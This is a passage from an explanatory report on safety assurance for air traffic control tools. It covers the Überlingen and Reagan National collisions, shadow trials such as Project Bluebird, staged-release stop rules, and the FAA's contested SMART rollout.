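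On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Zurich air traffic control was handling both aircraft, and one controller was working all the airspace while a colleague rested. Technicians were changing the sector boundaries in the computer system and had switched the radar display to a fallback mode.

In that mode, the conflict alert no longer appeared on the display. The controller knew that the separation minimum had risen from 5 to 7 nautical miles, but not that the alert was gone. Neither the briefing nor the display had made the alert's absence clear. The BFU estimates that the alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, almost two minutes before the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend.

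The loudspeaker alert still worked, but nobody in the room heard it. It sounded once and did not require anyone to acknowledge it. It was still set for 6.5 miles, although the minimum separation that night was 7 miles, so it came after separation had been lost. The aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots, which left only 32 seconds before the collision.

By then the controller had already told the Tupolev to descend. The onboard collision avoidance systems told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The missing alert is only part of the explanation. BFU names the late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the system's advice as the immediate causes, along with failures in staffing and in the international rules for such systems.

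A conflict alert at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe did work, going off more than two minutes before the collision. A controller there began calling Zurich within about 12 seconds and tried eleven times, but the technicians had also disconnected Zurich's direct telephone lines, so the warning never reached the controller who could have acted on it.

Zurich's provider could have exposed the problem by rehearsing the maintenance night in a simulator, with a controller working in fallback mode and without the direct telephone lines while two aircraft converged at the same level. It could more simply have asked the controllers which alerts they had in that mode. The BFU found that most of the controllers it interviewed were not fully familiar with what they lost in fallback mode.

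Hindsight is a bigger problem here. Anyone planning the work could have foreseen the loss of the alert and the telephone lines. It would have been harder to predict that a late flight into a small airport would keep the controller busy at a second screen, or that the backup telephone would also fail. Few rehearsals would include all of that. But the provider's safety staff did not know about the planned work, so nobody did even an ordinary risk assessment of the predictable parts.

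### Reagan National, 2025: an alert that worked

In the January 2025 collision between a passenger jet and an army helicopter near Reagan Washington National Airport, the conflict alert was working. NTSB gives this sequence:

| Time before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 seconds | The alert sounds and flashes in the tower while the controller is dealing with another helicopter |
| 20 seconds | The controller asks the army helicopter's crew whether they have the jet in sight |
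| 17 seconds | The controller tells them to pass behind the jet, but a helicopter pilot presses the transmit button and blocks most of the message |
| 15 seconds | The helicopter's crew report an aircraft in sight and ask to keep clear of it visually; the controller agrees |
| 7 seconds | The alert stops, and returns only at the moment of the collision |

The controller responded to the alarm in about six seconds, but the response was inadequate. Under FAA procedures, the controller should have told the crews where the other aircraft was and, if possible, told them to turn a particular way, climb or descend immediately. The NTSB concluded that such a message to either crew could have prevented the collision. It also noted that the question the controller asked instead took less mental effort than composing that message, at a time when the controller was very busy.

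Frequent alerts may have contributed. An alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour, although some of these were the same alert continuing. The tower's controllers said they often got alerts for aircraft that were already moving away from each other. The system used three separate calculations to trigger alerts. In a given case, alerts from two of them could be far less urgent than alerts from the third, but all three produced the same sound and flashing letters. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, lists desensitisation as a concern. Neither document shows that desensitisation affected this controller's response.

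The alert would have passed a test of whether it detects converging aircraft. The useful test is to simulate the tower with its normal rate of nuisance alerts, one real conflict among them, and a controller working both positions. The trial team should record what the controller says to the pilots and how quickly. Wickens and colleagues used only radar data, which would have shown hardly any change in the helicopter's path and could not have shown that the controller reacted but said the wrong thing.

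This test might not have prevented the accident, because the alert's designers could not have known how one tower would combine its positions or use visual separation years later. But the FAA could have repeated the test at each tower as its traffic changed, and the steady stream of alerts at Reagan National was a good reason to do so. The NTSB now recommends that alerts indicate how severe a conflict is. Likelihood alerting, a related idea, indicates how probable the danger is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, an experimental study of cockpit traffic alerts, calls for more research on its benefits.

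### iFACTS: a tool without such a failure

NATS's iFACTS resembles learned advisory tools more than either alert does, because controllers use it to plan. It uses conventional calculations to predict aircraft trajectories up to 18 minutes ahead and show where they may conflict. NATS introduced it at its Swanwick centre in stages during 2011, after training controllers in simulators. iFACTS replaced their paper flight strips, so the change affected almost everything they did at their desks.

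No accident like the three above has been linked to iFACTS. That is encouraging but weak evidence of its effect on safety, because collisions between airliners in British en route airspace were already almost unknown. NATS has mainly publicised the increase in capacity, which is a different benefit.

A better measure would be how often aircraft lose separation per flight hour, before and after the change. The number of true short-term conflict alerts could be another. If the alerting system runs separately from the new tool and its settings stay the same, a rise in true alerts would suggest that controllers are resolving conflicts later than before. There would be far more alerts than accidents, so a change would show up sooner.

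### From fixed rules to learned advice

The pressure that led to the Guam settings applies equally to learned tools. SafeOPS accepted many missed go-arounds in return for few false predictions, but it made that choice openly and published the results. A developer could make a similar choice without noticing, by retraining a conflict model on alerts that controllers had marked as nuisances. If most of those alerts came from one part of a sector, the model might stop giving alerts there. An engineer could find the number 54 in a settings file at Guam. A neural network has no equivalent setting to inspect, so the developer would have to test the retrained model on known conflicts in every part of the sector.

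A learned model would also make an accident harder to investigate. After the Guam accident, investigators restored the original settings and calculated when the warning should have appeared. With a learned model, they could rerun the frozen version on the recorded inputs and get the same output, if someone had kept both. But they could not trace a wrong answer to a rule, or be sure that a correction would fix similar cases.

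The lesson from Überlingen applies more strongly to advice than to alerts. BFU says that a controller should not control traffic differently depending on whether the conflict alert is available. That is reasonable for a last line of defence, but a resolution tool is supposed to change how controllers work. If it is unavailable during maintenance, they lose a tool they have been using all day, so the display has to make it obvious that the tool is off.

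The Reagan National case is an argument for learned advice. The alert warned a busy controller of a problem, but the controller still had to work out what to say. A tool that also proposed a turn or a climb could have saved several seconds, if the proposal had been right and the controller had trusted it enough to read it out. But a conventional program could also make such proposals, and it would be easier for a provider to assure.

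## Shadow use and staged release

After tests, simulations and trials, a careful provider introduces the tool to live traffic in stages. It first runs the tool with the suggestions hidden from all controllers, then shows them to a controller who isn't working the traffic, then lets a few controllers use them at quiet times. It extends the tool to busy hours and other sectors only after these stages. A mistake can do more harm at each later stage, so the provider should decide in advance what the tool must achieve before the next stage begins, what would halt the rollout, and how controllers would go back to working without the tool.

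### Running the tool where nobody sees it

In shadow mode, a tool runs on live data but its output does not affect traffic. The resolution tool would receive the same radar tracks, flight plans and clearances as the control room, and software would store its suggestions for engineers to study.

Live data are messier than archived data. Updates arrive late, and wind estimates have to come from a forecast, whereas tests on past flights can use winds reconstructed afterwards. Keane and colleagues recommend comparing live values with the archived record for the same period, and raising a warning when the live data are older than a set limit.

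Shadow mode can also supply the large number of cases that trials with controllers can't. The tool in the earlier example made 50,000 suggestions a year. To show that it met its limit of one unsafe suggestion in 10,000, it had to make about 30,000 with none unsafe. Shadow mode would produce that many in seven months. If one unsafe suggestion turned up, the tool would have to make about 47,000 in total, which would take eleven months. A full year is better even if none turns up, because seven months would miss some seasons.

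Someone still has to determine which suggestions were unsafe. As with recorded traffic, if the controller doesn't follow a suggestion, engineers can only simulate what it would have led to.

Shadow results can be too favourable because the controller corrects problems that the tool's advice would have caused. Suppose the tool suggests a poor heading at 10:00 and the controller does something better. At 10:02, the tool bases its next suggestion on well-ordered traffic, but in real use it would have had to cope with the results of its own bad heading. This is especially a concern for a tool that plans several moves ahead.

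Because nobody acts on the advice in shadow mode, a shadow trial of any length provides no evidence about automation bias, workload or loss of skill, or about whether controllers would catch the tool's errors. It can't reveal effects like the one in the SafeOPS exercise, where a false go-around prediction led controllers to order a go-around.

### Bluebird's shadow trial

Project Bluebird planned a more ambitious shadow trial for 2026. According to Aerospace America, an AI agent would receive live data and send instructions to digital copies of the aircraft in the twin. The researchers would then compare its performance with that of the Swanwick controllers. Data would flow only outwards from the operations room, so the agent could not affect a real flight.

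In this design the agent has to handle the consequences of its own decisions, but its traffic soon diverges from the real traffic. If the agent stops the digital BAW123 at flight level 340 while the real controller lets it climb and turns AEU666, the twin has to simulate both aircraft from then on. The comparison with the controllers then depends on the twin's accuracy. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin's trajectory model did not yet learn from each aircraft's live radar track, which limits its short-term accuracy for individual flights.

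In the team's rehearsal with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while controllers handled the sector above it and then commented on the agent's work. The Alan Turing Institute called the results promising but gave Aerospace America no figures.

In January 2026 Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to a live data stream but was still developing the twin's ability to handle live data. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), published in March, reports two national awards and continuing research, but no shadow trial. No results seem to have appeared since. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* gives 2026 as the project's final year, so the trial may be late, or the team may have run it but not yet published. The twin's first live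 use was in recruitment, when NATS used a platform based on it to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025 (NATS, 2026).

A good result would not be enough to approve an agent as an advisory tool, because using it to advise controllers would need separate trials. Pepper and colleagues place live deployment of the agents outside the scope of their work.

### A spare controller

The next stage adds a licensed controller at a duplicate position. This person sees the live traffic and the tool's suggestions but can't talk to the aircraft. Before seeing what the working controller does, they record whether they would accept each suggestion.

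A spare controller can spot problems that an automatic check would miss. For example, a heading might keep flight AEU666 clear of other aircraft but send it towards a military area that is about to open, or a suggestion might be safe but arrive too late to use. The provider needs a rule that if the spare controller notices a real danger that the working controller seems to have missed, they should speak up, and the trial team should record that they did.

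This stage is more useful for finding new kinds of error than for confirming the error rate, because it produces too few cases. The tool makes about 137 suggestions a day, so a spare controller who sees a third of them for 60 days will judge about 2,700. Even if none of those is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe suggestions could be as high as one in 900.

The spare controller's acceptance rate is also a poor guide to live use, because the spare controller has time to think, no radio to answer and no responsibility for the outcome. The controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon were in much the same position.

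### Live use in small steps

Controllers then start acting on the suggestions. A provider might set criteria like these, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

| Stage | Needed to enter | Reason to stop | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The tool has passed its tests on recorded and simulated traffic | Live data differ from the archive by more than a set tolerance | Disconnect the data feed |
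| Spare controller | 30,000 shadow suggestions, none unsafe | The spare controller finds a kind of unsafe suggestion that is missing from the hazard log | Remove the display |
| One sector, quiet hours | Trials passed in every experience group; controllers trained to work with and without the tool | An aircraft loses separation after a controller follows a suggestion | Switch off and keep the same traffic limit |
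| One sector, all hours | Three months of quiet-hours use without a stop; a rehearsed failure at peak traffic | Short-term conflict alerts exceed a set number | Switch off while traffic managers reduce the flow |
| More sectors | Local tests and trials for each sector | A stop in any sector, until the safety team knows whether the cause is local | Switch off one sector or all of them |

Losses of separation are too rare to be the only reason to stop a staged release. In the earlier example, a tool ten times as dangerous as the provider allowed would still cause only one a year. True short-term conflict alerts are more common, so a rise in them would show sooner.

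Suppose the sector normally has four true alerts a month, and the provider wants to know if the tool doubles that number. If alerts occur independently, these are the chances that a stop rule will be triggered:

| Rule | Chance of stopping if nothing has changed | Chance of stopping if alerts have doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 8 alerts in one month | 5% | 55% |
| Stop at 19 alerts in three months | 4% | 87% |

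A one-month stage would miss a doubling almost half the time, so each stage needs a minimum length as well as a pass mark. A provider that ends a stage early because nothing has gone wrong may not have waited long enough for the problem to appear.

Starting at quiet times limits the harm, but the evidence then covers mostly easy traffic. Operation Blue Skies, a British trial that uses Google's AI forecasts to avoid contrails, takes this approach. The Week's *Operation Blue Skies* reports that controllers will ask some pilots over the eastern North Atlantic to change altitude by about 2,000 feet, on evenings and nights in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28. About 10,000 flights should pass through the airspace during the trial periods, but controllers will move only some of them.

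Controllers in the Blue Skies trial will skip a level change at the slightest operational concern, according to Ian Jopson of NATS, quoted in Watson's *Mit KI gegen Erderwärmung*. This rule works because the only consequence of skipping the change is a contrail. A controller who ignores a conflict suggestion still has to resolve the conflict, so a resolution tool needs a stronger fallback. The trial also won't show whether controllers could handle the extra level changes on a busy summer afternoon.

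Withdrawing the tool gets harder with each stage. In shadow mode, engineers can disconnect it without anyone in the control room noticing. After a year of full use, controllers may be out of practice at working without it, and the sector may be accepting 14 aircraft instead of 12. The provider therefore has to rehearse switching the tool off and keep the staff and procedures needed to do so. Any controller or supervisor should be able to stop the tool without proving that it is at fault, but only the safety team should be able to restart it.

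A recent FAA telecommunications failure shows the need for a firm stop rule. On 21 October 2026, a technician for the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. WUWM's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the technician tried again on 13 November, ran into a faulty fibre line, and forced the change through. The resulting flood of signals shut down the network, and the FAA grounded flights nationwide. L3Harris attributes the failure to incompatible routers and a recent upgrade to the line. A rule requiring engineers to restore the old set-up after a failed configuration, and to find the cause before trying again, would probably have prevented the shutdown.

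### SMART: 50 days of a planned 90

SMART serves traffic managers and flight planning but does not separate aircraft. It uses about 200 data streams, such as weather, schedules and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend routes and departure times. Its rollout is still relevant to controllers' tools because the FAA released it in stages, in public, and the dispute has largely been about whether those stages were meaningful.

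Several people review a recommendation before anyone acts on it. According to UA.News' *FAA expands SMART AI tool to 22 US air traffic centers* (2026), specialists at a SMART centre in Washington send it to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia, which forwards it to the units responsible for the airspace. Local managers there make the final decision. This review is a safeguard, but if the reviewers all rely on the same forecast, they could all miss an error in it.

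The FAA published little about testing before the launch. In May, Administrator Bryan Bedford said that three competing vendors had built digital twins that represented the airspace at "about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). It is not clear what the 96% measures, and an accurate model of the airspace doesn't show that a tool recommends good routes. In June, the FAA gave one of the three vendors, Air Space Intelligence, a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

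The FAA began limited use of its SMART airspace planning tool on 21 September around Washington's three main airports. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying "We slow roll this" at the launch. Duffy told travellers they might not notice a difference by Christmas. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* describes a plan to expand in phases over several months.

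The validation period was supposed to last 90 days, until about 20 December. On 10 November, after 50 days, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centres. According to MeriTalk, Bedford later explained that airlines and others had asked to try the tool on routes outside the Washington region.

The FAA's main published result is that SMART helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day. Scripps News also reports the FAA's example of a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. Each flight flew only one route, so the savings depend on an estimate of the time and fuel the other route would have taken.

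These figures also don't measure safety. A useful safety measure for a tool like SMART would be how often a reroute pushes a sector above its traffic limit. Even if the FAA had checked all 180 flights and found no such case, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7 per cent. The 50 days were all in autumn, so they provide no evidence of how SMART performs in summer thunderstorms or January snow, when planners probably need it most.

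Ending a validation early can be reasonable if the tool has already met criteria set in the plan. If those criteria had been 150 successful reroutes and a certain forecast accuracy, SMART could have met them by November. But the FAA has published no such criteria, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether SMART passed early or the FAA abandoned the test. The FAA also expanded from one region to the whole country in a single step, so it could not learn from a second region first.

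### What the critics and the FAA say

On launch day, Don Beyer, who represents the district that includes Reagan National, asked the FAA to suspend SMART. In Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he reports being told that controllers had not been consulted on the tool's design or trained to use it. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had not been involved in the design, testing or implementation, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). It therefore declined to comment on how SMART would affect controllers.

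In October, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART until the agency had answered questions about testing and oversight. Several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that most Democrats on the House transportation committee then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to review the FAA's safety risk management and performance measures for SMART.

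Twenty-four Democrats sent a further letter on 24 November. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) quotes their complaint that they had not yet received "any substantive information" showing proper validation before the expansion. They asked what data the FAA had used, how it measured the reliability of the recommendations, and what would keep traffic moving if SMART failed. CNA reports that they also cited claims of retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

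The FAA's case that SMART is safe rests mainly on the tool's limited role. In MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, the agency says that staff review every recommendation and that SMART can't replace controllers or take over an aircraft. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that officials said phased operational tests, employee training and assessments came before the national expansion. The officials may be right, but their statement that tests took place is much weaker evidence than the results would be.

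Bedford testified to a House subcommittee on 1 December. MeriTalk reports that he described SMART as separate from the systems in towers and en route centres, and said the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project. Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand, and Bedford named none. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) quotes Johnson's worry that "we are beginning to confuse speed with progress".

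Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this by giving SMART only the data available that morning and checking what it would have recommended. It should run the same test on a sample of ordinary days, because a tool that predicts every storm will also send flights around storms that never arrive.

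SMART's separation from controllers' systems is a good reason to doubt that it could directly cause a collision. It also supports the FAA's statement that SMART did not cause the ground stop of 13 November, three days after the expansion. But a bad plan can still overload a sector. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, argued that if SMART really left controllers' work unchanged, the unions would be saying so too.

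The critics have not shown that SMART is unsafe. They are politicians from one party, much of their evidence is the lack of published documents, and in their letters they identify no incident that SMART caused. Based on public information, the FAA is probably right that SMART carries much less risk than a tool that advises controllers, but it has not shown that 50 days were enough to justify using SMART nationwide. A provider with a conflict-resolution tool could not use the FAA's main argument, because its tool would directly affect the separation between aircraft.

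The questions were still unanswered in early December. Duffy was due to appear before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December to discuss the ground stop. A GAO review usually takes many months, so findings are unlikely before 2027.

### What to record after approval

Before anyone depends on the tool, the provider should decide how to monitor it. For each suggestion, the provider should log the inputs as the tool received them, the model version, the time the suggestion appeared, the controller's response, the clearance issued and what the aircraft did next. The log also has to cover periods without suggestions, because otherwise nobody can study the conflicts the tool missed.

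The same log can show changes in how controllers work. Suppose they take eight seconds on average to accept a suggestion in the first month and two seconds a year later. They may have become quicker at checking suggestions or stopped checking them. The provider can find out which by planting wrong suggestions in their next simulator session.

Checks on live inputs and prediction errors can show when traffic no longer resembles the data the model learned from. Each check needs a limit, with an action, a deadline and a named person responsible if the limit is exceeded. For example, if 1 per cent of climb-rate predictions are normally off by more than 300 feet a minute, engineers could be required to find the cause within a week when the share reaches 1.5 per cent. At 2 per cent, the tool could stop making suggestions that depend on a climb. Without such a rule, staff may get used to the higher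 figure, much as the FAA left Guam's temporary settings in place for two and a half years.

Incident reports have to include events in which no aircraft was affected. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) acknowledges that the agency used to identify risk by whether staff had followed the rules and kept aircraft separated, and that this did not always catch every aspect of the risk. If the tool suggests an unsafe heading and the controller rejects it, the rules have been followed and the aircraft stay separated, so the error could go unrecorded. A button marked "unsafe suggestion" would make such cases easy to report.

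Staff also have to feel safe reporting problems. The manual describes confidential reporting programmes for controllers and technicians, and another that combines controllers' reports with those from airlines. Nobody has established whether the claims of retaliation over SMART are true, but staff who believe them may not report the next problem. The provider should also promise not to use the acceptance log to discipline controllers, or they may start accepting suggestions to protect themselves.

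### When an update is a new change

The provider has to assess every update, but the original safety case may already cover some of them. The provider could agree a division like this with the regulator before the tool enters service:

| Update | New safety argument? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining with results inside agreed limits | No, only the agreed tests | The original case describes the method and the limits |
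| Retraining that changes more suggestions than agreed | Yes | Controllers' experience of the old version may mislead them |
| A new input, such as the aircraft's weight | Yes | The input can be late, missing or wrong |
| A new alert threshold with the same model | Yes | It changes the balance of missed and false alerts |
| A new way of displaying suggestions | Usually | Controllers may check them less carefully |
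| A higher traffic limit with the same software | Yes | Controllers have less time to check each suggestion |

The provider can use shadow mode again to run the new version unseen alongside the old one and compare their suggestions. The tool makes about 4,200 suggestions a month. If the two versions differ on 2 per cent of them, controllers have to review only about 80 cases to see whether the new version is better or worse. The comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make, so the new version still has to pass the full set of tests.

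The provider should also compare each version with the one the regulator first accepted. Five updates that each change 2 per cent of suggestions could together change almost 10 per cent, even though each is within a 3 per cent limit. A limit on the total change would trigger a new safety argument, and probably new trials, before the tool becomes very different from the one controllers tested.

If an update goes wrong, engineers can restore the previous version, but it may be out of date by then. They therefore have to keep testing that version on current flights for as long as they intend to rely on it, and controllers have to be ready to work without either version.
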